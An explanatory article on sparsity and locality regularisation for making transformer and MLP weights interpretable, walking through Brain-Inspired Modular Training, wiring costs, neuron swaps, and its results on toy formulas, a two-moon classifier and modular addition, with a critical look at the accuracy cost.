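# Sparsity and locality regularisation for interpretable transformer weights

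## Sparse weights, local weights and the parts of a transformer

Sparsity and locality regularisation are two ways of training a neural network so that a person can trace its connections afterwards. A regulariser is a term added to the training objective alongside the measure of task performance. A sparsity regulariser encourages the network to have few connections. A locality regulariser assigns each unit a position in a space and encourages short connections. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. Most work in the field analyses networks that have already been trained, whereas sparsity and locality methods aim to make the network easier to analyse by changing how it is trained.

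### From a layered network to a transformer

The plainest network to start from is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With one hidden layer between the input $x$ and the output $y$, the whole network is

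$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2 .$$

Row $j$ of $W_1$ holds the weights coming into hidden neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $W_2$ holds the weights going out. Training adjusts all of them in many small steps that each lower the error a little. An ordinary trained network is dense, meaning almost every weight is nonzero. Two neighbouring layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 connections between them.

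A transformer, the design behind current language models, contains MLPs and several other weight matrices. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through the whole network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back. The vector's coordinates are called channels.

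A token meets the matrices in a fixed order. The embedding matrix comes first and supplies the token's starting vector. Then comes an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another. It has several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices, the attention projections. Three of them turn the residual vector $h_t$ of token $t$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t .$$

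The head compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of the tokens $s$ available to it, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those shares. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_s A_{ts}\, v_s ,$$

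where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query. The shares $A_{ts}$ come out differently for every text, so they are activations. Only the four matrices are weights.

Next, an MLP of the form above processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to the stream. The model repeats this pairing of an attention layer and an MLP many times. The unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the attention layers and MLPs have added.

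The residual stream has few channels for the amount of information it carries. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Elhage and Nanda's paper points out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the channels by 100 to one, and they have to communicate through those channels with just as many neurons in the later layers.

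### Why dense weights are hard to read

Dense networks are hard to interpret because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Weights have a similar problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that the same weight can take part in many computations and contribute differently to each, so its behaviour on one set of texts is a poor guide to its role on another.

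The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is inside a quotation", that corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

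The pentagon shows what the network pays for the extra room. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the rest. This works as long as features rarely occur together. More dimensions make it cheaper. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give the bound for $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions: the largest overlap between any two is at least

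$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}} ,$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. In 1,000 dimensions that floor is only about 0.03.

The evidence for superposition in large language models is good but indirect. Liu, Liu and Gore found that four families of open models behave as their toy model predicts under strong superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the model's width. That count supports superposition only if the features belong to the model rather than to the extraction method, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They note that extraction methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each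 feature to have its own.

The toy-model paper's most suggestive idea about weights is that a dense network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, very sparse one. If that is right, one could try to train the large sparse network directly. This possibility motivates *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

### Counting and cutting connections

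A network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and three outputs is enough to define the terms. Neuron $a$ takes input $x_1$ with weight 2 and feeds output $y_1$ with weight 1. Neuron $b$ takes $x_2$ with weight −1 and feeds $y_2$ with weight 3. Neuron $c$ takes $x_3$ with weight 1 and feeds $y_3$ with weight −2. All other weights are zero, and there are no biases.

| Term | Meaning | In the three-neuron network |
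|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | The share of weights that are zero or near zero | 12 of the 18 weights are zero, or two-thirds |
| L1 penalty | A training penalty on the sum of absolute weights | The sum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10 |
| L0 constraint | A fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights | A limit of six allows this network; a limit of five forces out one connection |
| Modularity | How far a network splits into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between | It splits perfectly into three groups |
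| Circuit | A subset of units and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour | $x_1$, $a$, $y_1$ and the two connections joining them compute $y_1$ |
| Ablation | Replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average, or setting a weight to zero, to see what depends on it | Setting $a$ to zero wipes out $y_1$ and leaves $y_2$ and $y_3$ alone |
| Pruning | Removing units or weights, here mostly to find the smallest circuit that still performs a task | If the task is $y_1$ alone, $b$ and $c$ can go |

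L1 and L0 regularisation both favour sparse weights, but only L1 shrinks them gradually. An L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with equal force, so a weight that does little for the task shrinks to zero. L0 counts the nonzero weights, and shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the count. An L0 limit therefore needs a rule that sets weights to zero outright.

Weight sparsity is also different from activation sparsity, where few units are active on a given input. The toy features above were sparse in the activation sense. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its sub-networks on each token, but it is still dense by the definition in the table because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

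### Reordering the neurons

In matrix form, the three-neuron network has the diagonal matrices $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2, -1, 1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 3, -2)$. On the input $(1, -1, 3)$ the hidden activations are $(2, 1, 3)$ and the output is $(2, 3, -6)$. Now exchange neurons $a$ and $c$, letting each keep all its weights. The first and third rows of $W_1$ trade places, and so do the first and third columns of $W_2$:

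$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden activations are now $(3, 1, 2)$, and the output is still $(2, 3, -6)$. The outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged. The matrices contain the same numbers in different places, so the L1 sum is still 10 and there are still six nonzero weights.

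Nothing depends on the choice of numbers. The output of a hidden layer is a sum with one term per neuron, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this for any reordering $\pi$ of the neurons, with $w_j$ and $a_j$ the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $j$:

$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\, \sigma\!\left(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}\right) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma\!\left(w_j \cdot x + b_j\right).$$

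This is permutation symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, traces the idea to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Three neurons have six possible orderings, and for a layer of 256 the number of orderings has 507 digits. Nothing in ordinary training favours one ordering over another, so neurons 17 and 18 are neighbours only in computer memory.

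Transformers have further freedoms of this kind. Multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every dot product between them unchanged. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, as long as one rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. An L1 penalty removes some of this freedom because it depends on the axes. For example, rotating the vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees raises the sum of its absolute values from 1 to about 1.41. The penalty can therefore make individual channels meaningful, but not their order.

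A wiring cost can distinguish the two networks because it multiplies each weight's absolute size by the length of its connection and adds up the results. If the units of each layer sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, and a connection's length is one step up plus the number of steps sideways, the original three-neuron network has a wiring cost of 10. After the exchange, the four connections of $a$ and $c$ each have length 3 and the wiring cost is 22, although the network computes the same function. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) built their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), on this difference. They conjecture that permutation symmetry makes artificial networks less modular than brains, where longer connections use more energy and volume and cause more delay.

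### Connection costs and clusters before 2023

The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed in the nineteenth century that pressure to save on wiring might shape nervous systems. In 1992, Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan tried a bias towards short connections in simulated networks. The bias made the networks more modular, but later work with other learning algorithms failed to reproduce the result.

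Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the idea with simulated evolution instead. They evolved small networks to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" had a target pattern on both its left and right halves. Selection favoured performance alone in one condition, and both performance and a low connection cost in the other. The connection cost was the sum of squared connection lengths, with the nodes placed to make that sum as small as possible. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance, was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The networks separated the left inputs from the right in 56 per cent of the runs with the connection cost and in none of the runs without it. Networks evolved with the connection cost also performed slightly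 better, and when the task changed to "left or right" they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the other networks.

In a control experiment, Clune and colleagues penalised the number of connections but ignored their length, and got qualitatively similar results. This matters a good deal for the case for locality, because the results in these tiny networks may have come mostly from having few connections. A follow-up by Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that penalising connections also leads to modules nested within modules.

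Daniel Filan's group at Berkeley asked how modular networks become under ordinary training. They measured clusterability, which depends on the weights alone. An algorithm divides the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and the measure is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} ,$$

where the numerator is the total connection strength leaving group $i$ and the denominator is the total strength attached to its neurons. Dividing by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection strength that crosses its boundary. To see whether learning had arranged the weights, and not merely made some of them large, the group compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

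The first report, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found somewhat less modularity than its title suggests, and calls the networks "still rather monolithic". With four groups, pruned networks trained on handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 2.00, against 2.04 for their shuffled copies. Seven in ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies, so the effect is probably real, but half of a typical group's connection strength still went outside the group.

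The fuller study that replaced it, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), extended the tests to large image classifiers. Each was more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself. The study also tested a regulariser that rewards clusters directly, without needing neuron positions. In small pruned networks, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. The L1 penalty raised clusterability in MLPs before pruning, but after pruning, the L1-trained MLPs were the only ones no more clusterable than an untrained network. This suggests that a penalty that only shrinks weights does not reliably sort them into modules.

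## Charging each connection for its length in a simple network

Brain-Inspired Modular Training starts from an ordinary MLP with an L1 penalty, assigns a length to every connection, and periodically swaps neurons. The neurons' positions affect only the penalty and the swaps, and are not used to compute the network's output.

### Positions, lengths and the training loss

Liu and colleagues place each layer of neurons on a horizontal line, with a gap $y_*$ between one line and the next. The $n_i$ neurons of layer $i$ sit at even intervals up to a width $A$, so neuron $j$ has the coordinates

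$$(x_{ij},\, y_{ij}) = \left(\frac{A\,j}{n_i},\; i\,y_*\right).$$

The length of the connection from neuron $j$ in layer $i-1$ to neuron $k$ in layer $i$ is the sideways distance plus the gap:

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_* .$$

Straight-line distance would also work, and so would a three-dimensional layout. With these lengths, the wiring costs of the weights and biases are as follows, each bias counting as a connection of length $y_*$:

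$$\ell_w = \sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|, \qquad \ell_b = \sum_{i,k} y_*\,|b_{ik}| .$$

Training then minimises the prediction loss plus both costs,

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,(\ell_w + \ell_b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty and $A$ sets how much extra a long connection costs. If $A = 0$, all the neurons of a layer sit at the same point and every connection has length $y_*$. The loss becomes $\ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda y_* \left(\sum |w| + \sum |b|\right)$, which is the plain L1 penalty.

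In a network with two layers of four neurons, $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.5$, the neurons of each layer sit at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A connection from the first neuron to the first neuron in the layer above has length 0.5, and one from the first to the fourth has length 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The penalty for the same weight is therefore four times as large on the second connection. With $y_* = 0.1$, the gap between layers that Liu and colleagues used for their formula experiments, the lengths are 0.1 and 1.6 and the ratio rises to 16.

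The penalty applies even to the straight connection, so it pushes each weight towards zero with strength $\lambda d_{ijk}$. By the end of training, a connection keeps a nonzero weight only if shrinking it slightly would raise the prediction loss by at least as much as it lowers the penalty, and this required increase is larger for longer connections.

The two versions of the paper differ in how often they apply $A$. The preprint of May 2023 spreads the neurons over a width of $A$ and then multiplies the sideways distance by $A$ again. In the example, this would make the long connection 3.5 units long, or seven times the short one. The journal version of December 2023 applies $A$ once, as the formulas above do. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by two of the same researchers, also applies it once, so the preprint's second multiplication is probably a mistake.

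### Swapping neurons

Gradient descent is bad at moving a neuron. Suppose that in the example the lower neurons are $a_1$ to $a_4$, the upper ones are $b_1$ to $b_4$, and four connections have nonzero weights: 1.0 from $a_1$ to $b_4$, 0.6 from $a_4$ to $b_1$, 0.2 from $a_1$ to $b_1$ and 0.4 from $a_2$ to $b_2$. The two strongest connections cross the whole width of the network. To shorten them, gradient descent would have to weaken both while building replacements elsewhere. The network's predictions would get worse on the way, so it is more likely to stay as it is.

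A swap avoids this because it changes the lengths without changing the prediction loss. Liu and colleagues look for useful swaps in three steps.

1. They give every neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute weights coming in and going out: $s_{ij} = \sum_p |w_{ipj}| + \sum_q |w_{i+1,jq}|$.
2. They take the $k$ neurons with the highest scores in each layer.
3. For each of these, they work out the wiring cost after an exchange with every other neuron in the layer, and carry out the exchange that lowers the cost most, if any does.

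In the example, $b_4$ has the highest score of the upper layer, 1.0, ahead of $b_1$ with 0.8. With $k = 1$ the search considers three exchanges:

| Layout | Cost of $a_1$–$b_4$ | Cost of $a_4$–$b_1$ | Cost of $a_1$–$b_1$ | Cost of $a_2$–$b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| $b_4$ trades places with $b_3$ | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| $b_4$ trades places with $b_2$ | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
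| $b_4$ trades places with $b_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The exchange with $b_1$ wins, although it makes the weak connection from $a_1$ to $b_1$ four times as long.

A layer of 20 neurons has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orderings, too many to try. With $k = 6$, the search evaluates 114 exchanges for that layer. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, it needs on the order of $nkL$ evaluations, each of which adds up the weights attached to two neurons. Liu and colleagues run the search once every 200 training steps. They usually let it reorder the inputs and outputs too, moving their labels with them. Because the search handles one layer at a time, it can't fix a poor arrangement that requires moving neurons in several layers together.

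Swaps were a late addition to the method. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, Liu recalled that an early network without them had twisted into something like a flattened double helix. He thought of making the positions trainable, but his supervisor, Max Tegmark, suggested trying swaps first because they were simpler.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used nearly the same search on small networks that steer an agent through a grid. The penalty and the swaps together lengthened training by 17 per cent, mostly because of the penalty.

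### Five versions of one network

Liu and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers on the same problem in five ways to separate the effects of the method's components. The network had to predict $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$ from four inputs. The natural solution is to compute the two products separately and then take their sum and difference.

| Training | Resulting network |
|---|---|
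| No penalty | Dense, with the lower test loss of the two extremes (no penalty and full BIMT) |
| L1 | Fairly sparse, without visible modules |
| L1 and length | Reasonably readable, with some long connections left |
| L1 and swaps | Reasonably readable |
| L1, length and swaps (BIMT) | The simplest graph, with two parallel modules |

BIMT had a lower test loss than L1 alone but did worse than training without a penalty. The latter difference is described as "small" in the preprint and "moderate" in the journal version.

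In the version with L1 and swaps, the L1 penalty ignores connection length, so the swaps need a separate measure of length that isn't in the training loss. A swap changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. Apart from side effects on the optimiser, swaps should therefore not affect training, and the result should be an L1 network with its neurons in a tidier order.

The pruning test fits this account. Liu and colleagues sorted each network's parameters by size, set those below a threshold to zero, and recorded the test loss as they raised the threshold. BIMT and the version with L1 and length gave the best trade-off between loss and remaining parameters, ahead of L1 alone. The length penalty seems to explain the improvement, while the swaps mainly made the graph easier to read. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that on some tasks swaps do little more than improve the picture. On others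 they also lower the prediction loss, because a layout with a lower length penalty lets the network keep more useful weights.

This is only one toy problem. The effect of length is also easy to confuse with the effect of a stronger penalty. Between two layers of four neurons with a gap of 0.1, the average connection length is about 0.73 when $A = 2$ and 0.1 when $A = 0$, so removing the distance term without raising $\lambda$ would make the average penalty about seven times weaker.

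Soligo and colleagues adjusted for this by using different ranges of $\lambda$ with and without length, and their results are less favourable to length. At a given success rate, networks trained with length were less sparse than those trained without it, but adding swaps removed this difference. Length and swaps both made modules more isolated, meaning that a larger share of the connection strength stayed inside them. This benefit shrank as the penalty grew, probably because a very sparse network has separate pathways anyway. Length, unlike swaps, also made the groups found from the weights more closely match the groups of neurons that were active together.

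That study used a slightly different penalty, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Soligo and colleagues penalised each connection by $\log\left((d - d_s)|w| + 1\right)$, where $d_s$ is a constant that keeps the penalty on straight connections small. The logarithm favours one large weight over several small ones. When $d - d_s = 1$, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39 and a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10, whereas the L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. When they removed the penalty on straight connections, the networks filled up with vertical connections, and the resulting modules matched the neurons' activity poorly.

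### Three formulas with a known structure

The next experiments tested whether the graph of a trained network reveals the structure of the formula behind its data. Liu and colleagues drew random inputs between −1 and 1, computed the outputs from a formula, and trained an MLP on these inputs and outputs alone. Its activation function was SiLU, $\sigma(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Training lasted 20,000 steps, with $\lambda$ ten times higher in the middle 10,000 than at the start and end.

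The first task had two independent outputs, $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$. The trained network split into two parts with no visible connection between them, one using $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other $x_1$ and $x_3$. Liu had interleaved the inputs to see whether swaps would sort them into the right groups.

The second task had three outputs, $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, so a network can compute each square once and share the results between outputs. BIMT left exactly three active neurons in the second hidden layer, one for each square.

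For the third task, the network had to compute a distance, $y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$. The obvious method is to compute the quantity under the root, $I$, and then take its square root. The third hidden layer had only one active neuron, and its activation followed $I$ closely.

The graphs show every weight as a line with thickness proportional to the weight's size, so the small ones are too thin to see. This could mislead readers if many small weights together mattered to the output, but Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that setting them to zero did not affect it.

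The few remaining weights can be written out as equations. In the first task, the network squares a number roughly as follows:

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x).$$

This works because SiLU is close to $u/2 + u^2/4$ near zero. The second term contributes about $1.41x + 1.08x^2$, and the first cancels most of the linear part. The match is imperfect, since the right-hand side is 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$. Liu also expected the networks to fail on inputs outside the training range, though he had not tested this. The networks' structure reflects how the formula is organised, but they approximate the formula only on that range.

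These results are encouraging, but the structures were easy to recognise because Liu and colleagues chose each formula for its structure and knew what to look for in the graph. Finding an unknown structure in real data would be a harder test.

### The two-moon classifier

The points in the two-moon dataset form two interlocking crescents on a plane, and the network predicts from a point's coordinates which crescent it belongs to. BIMT reduced the network to six useful hidden neurons and kept its accuracy at 100 per cent.

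Training went through three phases. For the first 1,000 steps the network mostly learned to fit the data. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000 it lost connections evenly, and both outputs, one per class, remained in use. It then dropped all the connections to the second output. The classifier's prediction depends only on the difference between its two scores, so it can leave one score fixed and adjust the other, with about half the length penalty.

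The final network is small enough to print. With $p = e^s/(1+e^s)$ as the probability of one class, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the score $s$ that starts from the activations of four first-layer neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \sigma(1.44x_2 + 1.43), & h_2 &= \sigma(1.34x_1), \\ h_3 &= \sigma(-3.29x_1 - 0.17), & h_4 &= \sigma(2.32x_1 - 2.07). \end{aligned}$$

The score combines them:

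$$s = 5.16\,h_1 - 6.36\,\sigma\left(-0.86\,h_1 + 1.72\,h_2 - 2.47\,h_3 + 1.99\,h_4\right).$$

In the first layer, one neuron responds only to $x_2$ and three respond only to $x_1$. Liu and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Each removal put some points on the wrong side, so the network had no spare connections.

It's less clear that the equation helps anyone understand the classifier better. Liu said in the interview that he had no good explanation of its inner activations, and suggested that the task has no parts for a network to separate. He also said that a different random seed, which changes the starting weights, gives a completely different graph. He proposed training a hundred networks and studying the most readable one. That may help someone who needs only one interpretable model, but it would be a poor way to judge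 how reliably the method produces them, because the best graph is little evidence of how readable the other 99 are.

### How modest the performance drop was

Liu and colleagues write that BIMT achieves interpretability with "no or modest drop in performance". Their preprint reported one figure per task for training with and without BIMT. For the formulas, the loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074, from 0.000011 to 0.000085 and from 0.00012 to 0.0013. After a reviewer asked for repeated trials, Liu and colleagues ran five random seeds and added an L1 baseline. The averages tell much the same story:

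| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | BIMT compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs, loss | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 1.4 times |
| Shared squares, loss | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 7 times |
| Distance, loss | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 11 times |
| Two moons, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | Equal |

"Modest" fits the first and last rows, but it fits the elevenfold increase in loss on the distance task only if one looks at the size of the errors. The loss is a mean squared error, so its square root gives the typical error, which grew from about 0.011 to 0.036. The average distance is about 1.04, so the BIMT network is off by some 3 or 4 per cent of a typical answer, and it still accounts for about 99.5 per cent of the variation in the outputs. That is good enough for seeing how the formula is built, but the larger error is a serious drawback if the network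 has to be accurate.

The L1 column shows that a sparsity penalty need not raise the loss this much. L1 alone raised the loss on the distance task by half and barely changed it on the shared squares. BIMT beat L1 in the five-way comparison, but its loss on both of these tasks was about seven times L1's. The cause of the gap is uncertain because this comparison does not hold the number of connections fixed, and the BIMT networks may also have been sparser. When the reviewer questioned the value of a method that reduces performance, Liu and colleagues replied that they could not tell whether sparsity or modularity was responsible.

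The same reviewer asked them to measure modularity, which they had judged by eye until then. They used Newman's score, which again compares the connections inside groups with those expected by chance.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Distance | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |

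BIMT scored highest every time, but on the three formulas L1 alone produced between 74 and 82 per cent of the improvement over ordinary training. Locality added a smaller gain, and on two of the three formulas it also brought most of the increase in loss. Similarly, in a control experiment by Clune and colleagues, penalising the number of connections worked about as well as penalising their length. The score is also a rough guide for layered networks. Soligo and colleagues point out that its chance baseline allows any two neurons to connect, whereas an MLP only connects neighbouring layers. An algorithm that maximises the score tends to split a module between layers.

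Their own experiments give a second estimate of how much performance is lost. When separate modules first appeared, the agent's success rate had fallen by an average of 11.4 per cent in a grid with moving obstacles, 12.5 per cent in a three-dimensional version and 0.8 per cent in a task about reaching the right key. The networks had also lost about nine-tenths or more of their parameters, but the modules had recognisable functions. Overwriting one module's parameters with a large negative value cut the agent's up and down moves by 95 per cent in one network, and overwriting a module in another network cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent.

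In one example from the same study, readability was useful and barely affected performance. Networks trained to play the video game Pong kept a perfect score with as few as 37 parameters. Their graphs showed a strong connection from the opponent's position, a shortcut that works only because the opponent always follows the ball. Other researchers had already found this weakness with a different method. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the network, which then played almost as well.

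## Regularised token embeddings in two algebra tasks

The inputs in the formula and two-moon tasks were numbers, but when the inputs are symbols, the network also has to learn an embedding for each one. Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to two such tasks, adding numbers modulo 59 and combining permutations of four objects. Both are useful tests because mathematicians understand them completely, and other researchers had already worked out how ordinary networks do the addition.

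### Penalising an embedding table

An embedding table $E$ has one row for each token and one column for each coordinate. With 59 tokens and 32 coordinates it holds 1,888 numbers, which start out random and change during training. A plain L1 penalty on the table is

$$\lambda_E \sum_{a=1}^{59} \sum_{j=1}^{32} |E_{aj}| .$$

The formula treats every entry separately, but the entries of a column tend to go to zero together. If every next-layer weight on coordinate $j$ is zero, changing $E_{aj}$ has no effect on the predictions for any token $a$, so only the penalty acts on the column's 59 entries, and it shrinks them all to zero. Likewise, as a column shrinks, the next-layer weights applied to it contribute less to the predictions, and their own penalty removes them.

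The embedding penalty in these two tasks appears to be plain L1, with no weighting by distance. Liu and colleagues write that the embeddings are "also regularized with L1", and their formula for the wiring cost covers only the weights and biases between layers. A distance-weighted penalty would need a position for every token, but tokens have none. The embedding coordinates do have positions, so connection length starts to matter at the first layer of the MLP.

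Another reason to penalise the embedding table is that a network could otherwise multiply all its embeddings by ten and divide its first-layer weights by ten. This would cut that layer's wiring penalty by nine-tenths without changing the network's predictions. The embeddings also have to be sparse in OpenAI's weight-sparse language models.

### Addition modulo 59

In addition modulo 59, sums wrap around to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network concatenates the two numbers' 32-dimensional embeddings and passes them through an MLP with two hidden layers, which gives each of the 59 possible answers a score. Training took 20,000 steps, with $\lambda$ at 0.1 for the first 5,000, 1 for the next 10,000 and 0.1 for the last 5,000. These values are a hundred times those in the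 formula experiments. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy, as did one trained without BIMT.

Ordinary networks solve this task with circles. They place each number $t$ at the angle $2\pi kt/59$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the rest of the computation: the hidden neurons combine the two positions into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and the score for a candidate answer $c$ is

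$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The BIMT network used only seven of its 32 embedding coordinates. They formed three modules: A on coordinates 11 and 12, B on 17 and 18, and C on 21, 22 and 23. The tokens form a ring when plotted on A's coordinates, another ring on B's, and a bow tie on C's. The wiring cost and the swaps probably put each module on neighbouring coordinates, since the L1 penalty does not depend on their order.

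Earlier researchers had to process the embeddings before they could see rings. A common tool is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network with 128 embedding coordinates and weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. They found that principal components matched the circles only loosely, so they used a Fourier transform to separate the circles by frequency. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also located the frequencies in a recurrent network on pairs of singular vectors, which are computed directions rather than single coordinates.

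### Why L1 lines the rings up with coordinates

If token embeddings lie on a ring of radius 1 in the plane of two coordinates, the absolute values of a token's entries add up to about 1.27 on average. If the ring is tilted so that it extends equally over all 32 coordinates, the average is about 5.09, four times as much. For $n$ coordinates the factor is $\sqrt{n/2}$. The sum of squares is 1 in every case.

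The first-layer weights can rotate to match, so the predictions need not change either. A penalty on the sum of squares therefore doesn't favour putting the ring on two coordinates, but an L1 penalty strongly does. The L1 penalty barely changes as the ring turns within its plane, so it determines which coordinates carry the ring but not where the number 0 sits on it.

Liu and colleagues say the L1 penalty on the embeddings "probably" causes the alignment. The wiring cost on the first layer also favours alignment, since a ring spread over 32 coordinates needs connections from all of them. They report no run without the embedding penalty, so the two causes are hard to separate.

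In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani apply an L1 penalty to the Fourier transform of the embedding and unembedding layers rather than to their raw coordinates. This directly favours weights that use few frequencies, and it made training up to three times faster. It requires knowing in advance that frequencies are the right description, whereas a penalty on raw coordinates requires no knowledge of the task.

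### Whether the modules vote

Liu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time and in combination:

| Removed | Left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | 100% |
| A | B and C | 15.25% |
| B | A and C | 29.33% |
| C | A and B | 33.67% |
| A and B | C | 3.39% |
| A and C | B | 5.08% |
| B and C | A | 10.28% |
| A, B and C | None | 1.69% |

The last figure is chance accuracy, one in 59. Removing the other 25 coordinates had no effect. Removing a single coordinate reduced accuracy less than removing its whole module. Accuracy was about 47 per cent after removing either of A's two coordinates, about 51 per cent after removing either of B's two, and between 74 and 78 per cent after removing any one of C's three.

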